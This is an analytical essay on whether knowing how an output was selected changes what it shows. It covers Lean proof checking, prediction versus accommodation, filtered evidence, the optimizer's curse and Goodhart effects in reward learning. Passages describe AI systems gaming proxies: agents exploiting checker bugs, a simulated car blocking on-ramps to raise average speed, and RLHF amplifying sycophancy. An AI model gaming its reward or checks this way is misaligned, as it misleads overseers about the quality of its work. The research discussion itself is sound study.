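The kernel is also software, and it has had bugs. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, De Moura (2026) reports that AI agents are very effective at finding them. An invalid proof that exploited a bug could pass the check. This is Armstrong's worry about outputs that a search has selected for passing inspection. In *Riemann con leche* (2026), Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, describes the worry as theoretical. He had not seen an agent try this unless someone asked it to.

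Lean's developers responded by adding more checkers, since a bug in one is unlikely to be in all the others. Lean now comes with four extra kernels, including con-leche, which AI wrote under Breitner's close supervision. Con-leche has its own proof of consistency, which the official kernel has checked. When an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November 2026, con-leche was among the first tools people used to check it.

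Buzzard advises running several tests on AI-generated Lean code before trusting it, so even for formal proofs, where a proof came from affects how carefully people should check it. But the tests examine the code, the statement and whether the kernel accepts the proof, so a proof that passes them all is no less valid because a machine wrote it.

### Does it matter whether a theory predicted the data?

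Science is a harder test for the content view because no kernel can check whether a scientific theory is true. Suppose two researchers propose the same formula for how far a steel cable stretches under different loads. One had all twenty measurements and built the formula to fit them. The other had only ten, and the formula then correctly predicted the rest. Philosophers call the first case *accommodation* and the second *prediction*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) defines *predictivism* as the view that evidence confirms a theory more strongly when the theory predicted it than when the theory accommodated it.

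If predictivists are right, history can matter even when the theory and the evidence are the same. Many people seem to agree, since a scientist who pretended to have predicted already known results would strike most of us as dishonest. *State of the field*, a survey of the debate, offers the natural explanation that the scientist is claiming more support for the theory than it has. This explanation works only if accommodation supports a theory less than prediction does.

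In *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, Hitchcock and Sober suggest that accommodation is defective only when it fails to guard against overfitting. A researcher with twenty adjustable numbers could fit a curve exactly through twenty measurements, but the curve would follow every small measuring error and would probably predict the twenty-first measurement badly. A formula that correctly predicts ten new measurements is less likely to be overfitted.

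A small calculation with invented figures shows how much a prediction could tell us. Suppose half of all researchers overfit. Formulas from careful researchers predict the next ten measurements 80 per cent of the time, and overfitted ones 10 per cent. After a successful prediction, the probability that the researcher was careful is

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1) ≈ 0.89.

It has risen from 50 to 89 per cent. A close fit to all twenty measurements would be much weaker evidence if the researcher had built the formula to fit them, because an overfitted formula would fit them too.

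On this account, a formula's history matters only as a sign of possible overfitting. Someone who has the formula and all the measurements can check for overfitting directly, for example by counting the adjustable numbers and seeing whether a simpler formula fits almost as well. If that inspection settles the question, knowing when the researcher saw the data adds nothing. Someone who holds the content view can therefore accept that predictions are impressive and still maintain that a full inspection would make them unnecessary. But the formula and the data may not always be enough for a full inspection, because they may not show how many other formulas the researcher tried and abandoned.

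In 2003, the philosopher Roger White defended the stronger claim that prediction typically supports a theory better than accommodation does, even for someone who fully grasps the theory and all the evidence behind it. He argued that a successful prediction is a sign that the theorist has a reliable way of arriving at true theories. Fitting known data is a much weaker sign, because a theorist who sets out to do so may well succeed even with a poor method. Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation*, nevertheless classes White as a "weak" predictivist, meaning someone who values prediction as a sign of some other merit.

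A defender of the content view could reply that a reader can understand a theory and its evidence without knowing exactly how strongly the evidence supports the theory. Scientists often understand both perfectly well and still disagree about the degree of support. In such cases a theorist's reliability is useful information, as White claims. But it seems to add nothing for a reader who has all the theorist's evidence and has worked out precisely how much support it gives. No actual reader of a complex theory is in that position, so White may be right about science as people practise it even if the screening-off condition holds for an ideal reader.

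Dellsén argues that history can also count in favour of accommodation, because data that a theory accommodated are less likely to have been manipulated or fabricated than data it predicted. A researcher who has already announced a prediction has a motive to make the results come out right, whereas nobody can have faked earlier results to suit a theory that didn't yet exist. The possible defect is in the data, and the theory may look sound. A reader could expose the fraud by repeating the measurements, but might not find it by reading the paper more closely.

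### What the evaluator must be able to extract

The content view depends on the evaluator being able to find everything that bears on an output's quality in its content. This can take work even when all the information is there. Szeider calculated that the algorithm behind OpenAI's main theorem is just an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which includes every input that could fit in any computer's memory. The algorithm refutes the hypothesis but won't speed up anyone's software. The paper doesn't mention this threshold, so Szeider had to derive it from the paper's parameters.

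Most readers, including experts, stop well before they have extracted everything an output contains. Two days after OpenAI's announcement, Fortnow had not verified the proof but thought it safe to assume that the hypothesis was false. By then there was a Lean proof, a separate paper from Anthropic, and simpler proofs from two other researchers. Fortnow's confidence was reasonable, but it rested on other people's work and a computer check. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow describes assuming that every new proof is wrong until convinced otherwise, but also says that with some famous results, Fortnow gave up on full understanding and trusted their authors and other readers. Benjamin Friedman, a postdoctoral fellow in Montreal, believes claims that Lean has verified but regards this as basically an appeal to authority. In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), Friedman doesn't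 claim to know that OpenAI's results are true before studying them and becoming personally convinced.

Mathematicians may rely on provenance even when judging their own proofs. Klement imagines finishing an intricate proof of a surprising theorem and wondering whether it can really be right. A record of judging proofs correctly is one source of reassurance. That reassurance rests on how the belief came about, and it would be weaker if the mathematician had been tired or under pressure to publish.

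So provenance is still useful to a councillor who can't follow the thirty-year cost calculation, or who can follow it but suspects that the author left out unfavourable evidence. People easily overestimate how much they have understood, especially when a text is pleasant to read. Residents may have preferred the winning draft partly because it made the calculation seem simpler than it was, and a councillor who reads it may get the same impression.

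## When knowing the selection process changes what an output shows

Whether the council should treat its two bridge reports alike depends partly on probability. The content view is right only if the screening-off condition holds, and the process view only if it fails. In simple models of selection, we can calculate whether the condition holds, and the result depends on what the process was choosing between.

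### The same words under different rules

In the essay *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (2007), Yudkowsky imagines a coin that lands heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time, with both possibilities equally likely at the start. Someone flips it ten times and truthfully tells us that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. Yudkowsky argues that the probability that the coin favours heads could then be almost anything, because it depends on how the speaker decided which flips to mention.

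Davis (2019), in *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her*, compares two reasons a speaker might report that flips four, six and nine out of ten were heads. A head is twice as likely from a coin that favours heads as from one that favours tails, so each head doubles the odds that the coin favours heads and each tail halves them. If the speaker had planned to report those three flips whatever they showed, the odds rise from even to 8 to 1, a probability of 0.89. If the speaker reports every head and no tails, the other seven flips must have been tails, and the odds fall from even to 1 to 16, a probability of 0.06.

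Under a third rule, which is closer to advertising, the speaker wants us to think the coin favours heads and names three heads at random whenever there are at least three. A coin that favours heads produces three or more in ten flips 99.7 per cent of the time, and a coin that favours tails does so 70 per cent of the time. The report is therefore only weak evidence that the coin favours heads, because it is just 1.42 times as likely from the first coin, which gives a probability of 0.59.

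LessWrong's *Filtered Evidence* defines filtered evidence as evidence that someone selected because it supports or opposes a hypothesis. Yudkowsky's other example is the Monty Hall problem. Money is behind one of three doors. We pick door 1, and the host opens door 2, which is empty. We see the same empty door in all three cases below, but what we should do depends on how the host chose it. If the host always opens an empty door that we didn't pick, and chooses at random when there are two, the money is behind door 3 with probability 2/3 and we should switch. If the host always opens door 2, the two remaining doors are equally likely. If the host opens a door only when we have already picked the money, we should keep door 1.

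People go wrong here by updating on the fact that door 2 is empty and forgetting that the host chose to show it. Grünwald and Halpern (2014), in *Updating Probabilities*, describe this as working in too small a space of possibilities. The small space contains only the places where the money could be, while the larger one also contains the host's *protocol*, meaning what the host would have done in each case. The small space is good enough under a condition statisticians call *coarsening at random*, which requires the chance of getting a particular report to be the same in every situation where that report would be true. The host who always opens door 2 meets this condition, but the usual host doesn't, because the usual host opens door 2 every time the money is behind door 3 and only half the time when it is behind door 1.

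Someone who watched all ten coin flips could ignore the speaker completely. The content view is strongest in this case, and a councillor who has inspected the bridge and redone the calculations is in much the same position. A councillor who has only the report is more like the listener who heard about three flips. Yudkowsky also warns that if we already know a subject well, including our own side's best arguments, we can't use the idea as an excuse to dismiss an awkward fact that an opponent selected.

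In the comments on the essay, Yudkowsky describes how our beliefs should change as the clever arguer lists signs that one of the boxes holds the diamond. Our probability for that box should start at one half, rise with each point, and then drop sharply when the arguer stops, because we now know there are no more points to come. Another commenter adds that if the finished case is exactly as good as we would expect from such an arguer when the evidence is evenly balanced, we should end up back at one half. So a reader has to ask how good a case the author could have made regardless of the truth.

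This assumes that we know the selection rule. Davis points out that a listener who is wrong about the rule can reach a badly wrong conclusion even if every statement they hear is true. A coin that lands heads 99 per cent of the time will still produce about 100 tails in 10,000 flips. A speaker whom we wrongly trust to be impartial could report only those tails, leading us to think the coin favours tails.

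### The optimizer's curse

Selection also distorts estimates, even when nobody is trying to persuade anyone. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, consider three options that are each truly worth 0. An analyst makes an unbiased estimate of each option's value, with errors that have a standard deviation of 1. But the analyst then picks the option with the highest estimate, which is 0.85 on average. Since that option is actually worth 0, the analyst can expect to be disappointed by 0.85.

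The disappointment shrinks when the options really differ, because a clearly better option usually wins on merit rather than luck. In Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their figures, the expected disappointment is 0.54 when the true values are one unit apart, and the analyst picks the best option 73 per cent of the time. When the values are three units apart, these figures are 0.07 and 98 per cent.

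Leaderboards for language models show this effect. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, examined the results of 173 models on SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 software tasks. Two models shared first place with 79.2 per cent. The researchers repeatedly re-ranked the models on random samples of the tasks, and estimated from the results that the top score was 0.9 points too high. The top score had risen 13 times in 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points. Keeping the tasks secret wouldn't reduce this error, because it comes from having only 500 of them.

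According to a 2026 post on Columbia University's statistics blog, also called *The optimizer's curse*, the curse is that the winner's estimate is too optimistic, but picking the winner may still be a perfectly good decision. To correct the estimates, Smith and Winkler propose pulling each one towards the normal value for options of that kind before comparing them, which they call "disciplined skepticism".

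### Choosing among different claims

In 1994 the statistician Philip Dawid pointed out that if the council already uses a report's score correctly, it shouldn't mark the report down any further because it won.

Suppose a panel rates 1,000 drafts, each of which makes a different recommendation about a different matter. The quality of the drafts follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Each rating is the draft's quality plus an independent error, which also has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Senn (2008), in *A Note Concerning a Selection “Paradox” of Dawid’s*, gives the formula for this kind of problem:

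expected quality = rating / (1 + error variance).

A draft with a rating of 3 therefore has an expected quality of 3 / (1 + 1) = 1.5. The formula doesn't include the number of drafts, so the expected quality is the same whether someone picked the draft at random or chose it as the best of 1,000.

The reason is easiest to see by writing out what we learn from the fact that the draft won:

P(quality | rating, won) ∝ P(quality) × P(rating | quality) × P(the other 999 rate lower).

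The last term depends on the draft's rating, since a draft with a higher rating is more likely to beat the others. Once we know the rating, the term is the same for every possible quality, so it cancels out. The argument also works for a councillor who reads the whole draft. If the panel chose by looking at the words, and the councillor can see the same words and knows how such words relate to quality in this pool, the councillor learns nothing more about the draft's quality from the panel's choice.

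Senn checked the formula by simulation, with an error variance of 4. In 500 runs, Senn picked one of ten candidates at random, and in another 500 picked the one with the highest score. According to the formula, each extra point of score should mean 0.2 extra points of true value. The simulation gave 0.19 for the random candidates and 0.20 for the winners.

Yudkowsky's bell-curve example of Goodhart's curse follows the same formula (11 / (1 + 10) = 1), so its result doesn't depend on how someone found the item. Winners disappoint people more than random candidates do because their higher scores contain more error, but an equally high score found by chance would contain just as much.

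The result supports the content view, but not taking scores at face value. A council that reads a rating of 3 as a quality of 3 will be wrong about unselected drafts too, but it will notice the problem mostly with winners because they have the high ratings. Correcting for the error can also change which draft ranks first. If the error variance is 4 in one group of drafts and 1 in another, a rating of 5 in the first group means an expected quality of 1, while a rating of 3 in the second means 1.5.

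### What the evaluator must already know

The formula works only if the evaluator knows a lot about the pool. With the variances in the worked example, the best of 1,000 drafts would normally have a rating of about 4.6, and the chance that it is no higher than 3 is well under one in a million. A council that saw a top rating of 3 should conclude that it was wrong about the pool, so the figure of 1.5 is no longer reliable.

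Chemists looking for drugs often test a family of similar compounds without knowing beforehand how good the family is. Senn points out that the other compounds' results are then informative about the top scorer. In one of his examples, the top compound scores 3, the others average 1, and a simple formula estimates the top compound's true value at 2. Senn's fuller formula also uses the other scores. If there are 100 compounds and all are equally good, it lowers the estimate to about 1, because the top compound was just lucky. If most of the variation is between compounds in the same family, the estimate can rise slightly above 2. Once the other scores are taken into account, the fact that this compound came first doesn't change the estimate.

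Drafts from one language model are a family in this sense. The council would like to know whether the other 999 drafts were nearly as good as the winner or hopeless, but it can't learn this from the winning text alone.

Vague assumptions about the pool usually do little harm, but they can cause serious errors after selection. In *Adjusted Bayesian inference for selected parameters*, Yekutieli (2018) simulated 100,000 quantities with noisy measurements and picked out the 932 with the most extreme measurements. An analyst who knew the true distribution of the quantities could give ranges that contained the true value for the intended 95 per cent of the selected ones. An analyst who assumed that every value was equally likely gave ranges that were right for 95 per cent of the whole set, but for only 65 per cent of the selected ones. In a remark added to Senn (2013), *Dawid’s Selection Paradox*,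 Dawid warns that choosing what to estimate after seeing the data can make the answer enormously more sensitive to the starting assumptions.

Real data can supply those assumptions. In *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025) used 167 experiments at Meta that had later been repeated. Pulling the original results towards the average for such experiments reduced their average error by 12 per cent compared with taking them at face value, and a more flexible version reduced it by 21 per cent.

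### Choosing among wordings of one claim

The calculation changes if all the candidates support the same claim. Senn calls this the sting in the tail of Dawid's result. Suppose a laboratory takes 200 measurements of a single drug, splits them at random into ten groups of 20 and reports the group with the highest average. Even a strict follower of Dawid has to correct for the selection, because the nine unreported groups also measured the same drug.

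Mandel and Rinott (2007), in *On statistical inference under selection bias*, show how large the correction can be when a drug is tested on 20 people per trial and we hear about a trial only if at most one person has a bad reaction. Suppose exactly one person does in the trial we hear about. If every trial tests a different dose with its own risk, the risk at this dose probably lies between 1 and 24 per cent, and the selection doesn't change that estimate. If researchers keep testing the same dose until a trial comes out well, the risk could be anywhere from 6 to 98 per cent, because even a dangerous drug will produce a reassuring trial if they test it often enough.

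Yekutieli turns this into a general distinction. A quantity is "random" if the process draws a new value along with each new piece of data, and "fixed" if it draws the value once and then keeps drawing data until something passes the filter. Dawid's result holds for random quantities. For fixed ones we have to divide by the chance of passing:

P(value | data) ∝ P(value) × P(data | value) / P(passing | value).

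How an exam score was selected can change what it implies about a student's ability. Suppose ability has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, exam scores add an error with the same variance, and only scores above 0 count. A student who sat the exam once and scored 1 has an expected ability of 0.5. If every student can resit until they score above 0, and only that score is recorded, a score of 1 implies an expected ability of just 0.10, because weak students now get positive scores too.

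A persuader who tries out different wordings of one claim is in the same position as the student who resits. The claim is true or false once and for all, and only the wording changes. Suppose that a given wording convinces readers with probability 0.5 if the claim is true and 0.05 if it is false. The persuader tests n wordings independently on people like us and shows us one that worked. The *likelihood ratio*, which measures how much more often this happens with true claims than with false ones, is

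(1 − 0.5^n) / (1 − 0.95^n).

The table starts from even odds that the claim is true.

| Wordings tried | Chance that at least one convinces, if true | Chance that at least one convinces, if false | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 10 | 0.91 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 0.40 | 2.49 | 0.71 |
| 50 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.08 | 0.52 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.994 | 1.006 | 0.50 |

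Being convinced by an argument is good evidence for its conclusion if the persuader tried only one wording, but practically no evidence if they tried 100 and chose the most convincing, even though the words may be exactly the same. This supports judging an output by how it was selected, because the reader needs to know how many wordings the persuader tried and can't learn that from the one they chose.

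The persuader knows how many of the 100 wordings worked. About 50 would work if the claim were true and about five if it were false, so the full tally would almost settle whether the claim is true. Showing only one success hides that tally from the reader. A reader who could ask the persuader one question should ask how many wordings failed.

How quickly the evidence weakens with more attempts also depends on how careful the reader is. Suppose a wording for a false claim had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of convincing us. Even after 100 attempts, the likelihood ratio would be about 100. Similarly, the history of a computer-checked proof matters very little because the checker almost never accepts an invalid proof.

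### When the wordings are not independent

Real drafts of one argument resemble each other, so they tend to succeed or fail together. If 100 drafts were slight variations on ten different arguments, and the variations made no difference, the persuader would in effect have had ten attempts, and the likelihood ratio would be 2.49. If all 100 drafts succeeded or failed together, the persuader would in effect have had one attempt, and the ratio would return to 10.

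It also matters whether extra attempts help true and false claims equally. dkl9 (2023), in *Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero*, argues that for many false claims an arguer with ordinary resources can't make a convincing case at all. Suppose that 5 per cent of false claims are convincing in any wording and the rest are convincing in none, while each new wording of a true claim is a fresh chance to convince the reader. After 100 attempts, the chance of success is nearly 1 for a true claim and still 0.05 for a false one. The likelihood ratio is then about 20, so success is stronger evidence for the claim than it would be with only one attempt.

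Selection can also make a convincing report count against its claim. A true claim might rest on one difficult argument that readers either follow or don't, however it is worded, while a false claim can appeal to a different prejudice in each draft. After 100 attempts, the chance of having produced a convincing report would be 0.5 for the true claim and 0.994 for the false one. The ratio is about 0.5, so a convincing report should make us a little less confident in the claim.

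In all of these examples, a single wording convinces half the time if the claim is true and 5 per cent of the time if it is false. Someone could measure those two rates carefully and still not know whether the best of 100 wordings is strong evidence, worthless or slightly misleading. Armstrong and Yudkowsky expect a powerful search to find a way to convince us of nearly anything. dkl9 is thinking of human arguers, who often run out of ideas, so both views could be right.

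### A source that has changed

Training a model on people's approval changes the pool of outputs itself, whereas in the cases so far someone chose from a fixed pool. A council may have learned from years of consultants' reports that a rating of 3 usually means a quality of 1.5, but that relationship may not hold for the trained model's drafts.

Suppose training makes every draft sound better, adding 2 points to its rating without changing its quality. The council should subtract those points first, so a rating of 3 now implies an expected quality of (3 − 2) / 2 = 0.5. If training instead makes ratings less reliable, raising the error variance from 1 to 4, a rating of 3 implies an expected quality of 0.6. But if training raises the average quality of drafts by 2 points, as its developers hope, and changes nothing else, a rating of 3 implies an expected quality of 2.5. If the council knows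 only that a model was trained on approval, it knows that its old experience may no longer apply, but not whether relying on that experience would overestimate or underestimate quality.

A pool can change even without training. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) let language models rewrite their own instructions and keep a rewrite if it scored better on a small set of test questions. The first rewrite of a crude one-sentence instruction often helped, and on one task at least 75 per cent of first rewrites were improvements. Once the models had a better instruction to start from, only 4 to 39 per cent of rewrites improved on it, and the average rewrite was worse than the instruction it replaced.

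The same measured gain is therefore weaker evidence of real improvement later on. Suppose a rewrite's true effect and the error in measuring it have equal variances. Its expected effect is then halfway between its measured gain and the average effect of such rewrites. If the average early rewrite gains 4 points, a measured gain of 4 points implies an expected gain of 4. If the average later rewrite loses 6 points, the same measured gain implies an expected loss of 1. Under these assumptions, Hu and Tang's rule would accept the later rewrite only if its measured gain were more than 6 points.

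An evaluator can also be well calibrated on a broad mixture of outputs but poor at comparing the ones it has to choose between. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) gives an example in which a language model judges four answers to one question. A perfect judge would pick an answer worth 0.90, while a judge that gives all four the same top score can only pick at random and gets 0.74 on average. Its scores might still match quality well across many questions, because it gives high scores on easy questions, where most answers are good. Similarly, a panel of residents with an excellent record on reports about roads, schools and bridges might be unable to tell apart 1,000 drafts about one bridge.

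A changed source therefore supports the process view in a way that a choice among existing drafts does not. If two people read the same output equally carefully, the one who knows that the source has changed has good reason to be less sure of their judgement. The content view holds again once the evaluator has checked enough outputs from the new source. Hu and Tang found that testing the first and current instructions on 64 questions not used in the selection removed the average bias, though any single estimate was still off by about 6 points. Such checks need questions with known answers.

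### Which of these is the bridge report?

The 1,000 bridge drafts combine two of these situations. The panel was choosing between claims, because some drafts recommend repair and others replacement, and also between wordings, because hundreds of drafts support each recommendation.

Suppose there are 500 drafts for each side, and each draft has a 0.5 chance of convincing the panel if it argues for the better course and a 0.05 chance if it argues for the worse one. About 250 drafts for the better course and 25 for the worse one will be convincing. If the panel picks one of these at random to send to the council, that draft will recommend the better course about 91 per cent of the time, the same as if there had been only one draft. The large number of attempts doesn't make the recommendation less reliable here, because both sides had the same number and the recommendation could have come out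 either way. The panel in fact sent its favourite, which may not be typical of the convincing drafts. How much that matters depends on how far the panel's approval diverges from quality among the drafts it rates highest.

Now suppose a construction firm that wanted a new bridge had ordered 500 drafts, all in favour of replacement, and sent the council one that had convinced a test panel. Like Yudkowsky's clever arguer, the firm chose its conclusion first, and it would almost certainly have found a convincing draft whether or not replacement was the better course. The council should therefore stay at 50 per cent until it has checked the reasons itself, even if the text is identical to the one the residents chose.

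Often nobody tells the evaluator which kind of process it was. Yekutieli says that whether a quantity counts as fixed or random has to be decided case by case, and disagrees with Senn about Senn's example of the drug compounds. Senn treats each compound's effect as a fresh draw. Yekutieli replies that these are particular compounds whose effects would stay the same if someone repeated the experiment, so the leader's estimate should be lower. Rasines and Young (2020), in *Bayesian Selective Inference*, suggest making the correction whenever the process is unclear, to avoid any possible bias.

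That policy is cautious, but it can waste good evidence. If the council applied the policy to the residents' panel, it would ignore a recommendation that was probably right. Suppose the council thinks the report is equally likely to have come from the firm or from a panel choosing at random among convincing drafts on both sides. A convincing report in favour of replacement then has a likelihood ratio of 1.75, and the probability that replacement is better is 0.64. Finding out who ordered the drafts, and whether any argued for repair, would either raise that probability to 0.91 or return it to 0.50.

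## How far approval and quality separate as selection gets stronger

Approval from the residents' panel may largely coincide with quality if residents mostly like sound reports. How reassuring that is depends on how closely the two match.

On the most favourable reading, Garrabrant's mild case, approval and quality follow a joint bell curve, here with a correlation of 0.9. If we measure both in standard deviations from the average draft, the highest approval among 1,000 drafts averages 3.24, and the winner's quality averages 0.9 × 3.24 = 2.92. The panel overrates the winner by 0.32 on average, but the winner is still far better than a draft picked at random. An infallible judge of quality would have picked a draft with an average quality of 3.24, so by relying on the panel the council gets a draft about a third of a standard deviation worse.

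With a million drafts, the winner would average 4.86 on approval and 4.38 on quality. The gap has grown to almost half a standard deviation, but quality is still rising. Even with a correlation of 0.5, the best of 1,000 would average 1.62 on quality. If real panels worked like this, stronger selection would lead them to overrate their favourites more, but would never lower the favourites' average quality.

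### What a high correlation guarantees

That example is reassuring more because it assumes a bell curve than because the correlation is 0.9. Suppose the panel's ratings match quality exactly for 99.9 per cent of the pool, but the top-rated 0.1 per cent of drafts share a hidden flaw that makes each one 15 points worse than its rating, where a point is one standard deviation of the ratings. The correlation across the whole pool is still about 0.9, because so few drafts are affected.

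The best of 10 drafts now has an expected quality of about 1.4, and the best of 100 about 1.1. The best of 1,000 has an expected quality of −6.2, because the winner has the flaw 63 per cent of the time. A council that checked the panel's record on a few hundred random drafts would probably have found perfect agreement.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives a definition of *reward hacking* that fits this example. A measure is a correlated proxy if it correlates positively with the true goal across the behaviour of some original system. Reward hacking occurs when a system optimised for the proxy does worse on the true goal than the original did. In one of the paper's examples, a few self-driving cars share a simulated road with human drivers. Among human drivers, higher average speed goes with shorter journey times. An AI trained to raise average speed blocks the on-ramps,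 so motorway traffic moves freely while the cars on the ramps wait indefinitely.

By this definition, the panel's favourite is a case of hacking only if it is worse than an average draft. A winner that is merely mediocre, or good but overrated, doesn't count.

Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a lower limit on how much quality must improve:

quality gain ≥ (approval gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)) / r.

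Both gains are in standard deviations of the original pool, and r is the correlation in that pool. χ² (chi-squared) measures how far selection has moved the outputs away from the original pool. To calculate it, we divide each output's probability after selection by its probability before, subtract 1 and average over the selected outputs. For best-of-n, χ² is (n − 1)² / (2n − 1), or roughly n/2 when n is large.

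With bell-curve approval scores and a correlation of 0.9, the best of 10 gains 1.54 standard deviations on approval and χ² is 4.26, so quality must rise by at least 0.71 standard deviations. This guarantee shrinks as n grows and disappears past about n = 57. For the best of 1,000, the formula allows quality to fall by about seven standard deviations, which is not much worse than the flawed drafts. Quality doesn't have to fall past n = 57, and it doesn't when approval and quality jointly follow a bell curve. But the correlation alone isn't enough to justify confidence in the best of 1,000.

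The formula suggests remedying this by penalising the system for moving away from its original behaviour. Laidlaw and colleagues tried this in five settings. In one, they trained a language model and used a larger reward model to stand in for the true goal. The original language model scored 16.4 on this measure. Training without a penalty lowered the score to 9.2, while training with their χ² penalty raised it to 16.9. The usual penalty in RLHF did almost as well, at 16.8.

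### When extreme approval signals extreme error

We can also treat approval as quality plus error. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that which of the two is more likely to be extreme depends on the error's *tail*, meaning how quickly large errors become rare. If errors follow a bell curve, large ones become rare extremely fast. Under a *heavy-tailed* distribution, which is common for financial returns, they become rare more slowly than under any exponential curve. When the sum of two heavy-tailed quantities is huge, it is usually because one of them is huge.

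The table compares bell-curve error with heavy-tailed error. In both columns, quality follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the error is independent of quality, and the correlation between approval and quality is 0.9. The heavy-tailed error follows a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, scaled to the same variance as the bell-curve error.

| Approval score | Expected quality, bell-curve error | Expected quality, heavy-tailed error |
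|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| 4 | 3.2 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 4.1 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 8.1 | 0.4 |
| 20 | 16.2 | 0.2 |

At a score of 3 the two columns barely differ, so a council that had seen only ordinary scores couldn't tell which kind of error it faced. With heavy-tailed error, about one draft in 4,000 scores above 5, and such a draft is probably worse than one that scored 3. As the score rises further, expected quality falls back towards zero, the average of the whole pool.

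Kwa and colleagues call this outcome "catastrophic Goodhart". In their model, selection keeps any output whose approval is above some threshold, and the threshold then rises without limit. They prove that the expected quality of the surviving outputs returns to the pool's average under these conditions:

- Quality and error are independent, and quality has a finite average.
- The error is *subexponential*, a slightly stronger requirement than being heavy-tailed. If we add two independent errors, the chance that the sum exceeds a very large value is about twice the chance that a single error does.
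- Extreme quality is much rarer than extreme error. For some power p greater than 1, t^p × P(quality > t) / P(error > t) shrinks to zero as t grows.

The winner is then, on average, only as good as a random draft, because all the selection pressure has gone into finding the judge's errors.

They also prove an optimistic counterpart, in which expected quality rises without limit as the threshold rises. This result assumes that quality and error are independent, that quality has a finite average but no upper limit, and that the error's tail thins so fast that P(error > t + 1) / P(error > t) shrinks to zero as t grows. Bell-curve errors meet the last condition.

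Both results assume that scoring errors are independent of quality, and the optimistic one can fail badly without that assumption. In a counterexample from the paper, quality follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Outputs within one standard deviation of the average are scored with errors that have a standard deviation of 2, while better and worse outputs get scores that match their quality exactly. None of the errors is heavy-tailed, and they average zero at every level of quality. Yet at extreme scores almost every selected output is a middling one with a large positive error, and expected quality returns to zero. A panel could produce this pattern if it scored excellent and terrible reports reliably but was erratic about the ones in between.

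The usual RLHF penalty for moving away from the starting model is based on the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. To compute this divergence, take the logarithm of the ratio of each output's new probability to its old one, and average it over the new model's outputs. Kwa and colleagues prove that this penalty can't rule out the catastrophic case when scores are heavy-tailed. A model can behave almost as before but very rarely produce an output with an extremely high score. This can raise its average score as high as we like, with almost no penalty and almost no change in quality.

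The two open reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested didn't seem to work like this. Their scores mostly looked light-tailed, although one test on random strings was ambiguous. A deliberate search for high-scoring strings found nothing worth exploiting. Kwa and colleagues also point out that a limit on scores prevents the catastrophic case. A panel that can't give more than ten out of ten is therefore safe from heavy-tailed error, but not from the hidden flaw, because the flawed drafts need only reach the top of the panel's scale.

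### Why a trait can rise and then fall

These examples have a common structure, which Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, express in two formulas. Let g be any trait of an output, such as whether it flatters the reader or how good it is, and let r be its reward, meaning the score that selection favours. For training with a KL penalty, the average of g changes by

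Cov(g, e^(βr)) / E[e^(βr)].

Here β is the selection pressure, which is higher when the penalty is weaker. The covariance Cov measures whether outputs with more of the trait also tend to have a larger weight e^(βr), and E is an average. Both refer to the original pool, before any selection. For best-of-n the change is

n × Cov(g, U^(n−1)),

where U is the share of the pool that scores no higher than the output in question. The average of U^(n−1) is 1/n, so multiplying by n is the same as dividing by the average weight, and the two formulas have the same form. A trait becomes more common exactly when it goes with higher weight in the original pool.

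Selection always gives more weight to outputs with higher approval, but how the weight rises with approval depends on the selection pressure. Under weak pressure, average quality changes by approximately β × Cov(g, r), where β is the strength of selection, g is quality and r is approval. Every output in the pool contributes to that covariance. If approval and quality are positively correlated, a little selection for approval will therefore improve average quality.

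Under strong selection, only outputs near the top of the pool have much weight. In a best-of-1,000 contest, an output that beats 99.9 per cent of the pool has a weight of 0.37, while one that beats half of it has a weight of about 1 in 10^301. The covariance between quality and this weight can be negative even when the covariance between quality and reward is positive.

Shapira and colleagues give an example of such a reversal, which some made-up numbers can illustrate. Suppose half the drafts in a pool are sound, and all of those score 1 for approval. Of the unsound drafts, 95 per cent score 0, and the other 5 per cent are very persuasive and score 4. Unsound drafts therefore average 0.2, against 1 for sound ones, so approval is a reasonable guide to soundness. Picking the highest-scoring of five random drafts raises the chance of getting a sound one from 50 to 86 per cent. But 100 drafts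 will usually include a very persuasive unsound one, so the highest-scoring of 100 is sound only 8 per cent of the time.

With penalised training, the share of sound outputs from this pool stays above one half until β reaches about 0.8, then stays below one half. The reversal can also go the other way. If the brilliant drafts were the sound ones, weak selection would lower the share of sound outputs and strong selection would raise it. So a trend under mild selection doesn't show whether stronger selection will help or hurt.

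Shapira and colleagues focused on *sycophancy*, which here means agreeing with a user's mistaken belief. For each of many questions containing such a belief, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them all with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. When the researchers applied best-of-n, agreement became more common on those questions as n grew and less common on the rest. The average scores thus predicted the direction of change in this experiment, though in theory this is guaranteed only for weak pressure.

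### Measuring the turning point

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton of OpenAI measured how such a curve rises and falls in practice. Human ratings were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, then optimised language models against the smaller ones. They used the gold model's score as the measure of quality and the smaller model's score as the measure of approval.

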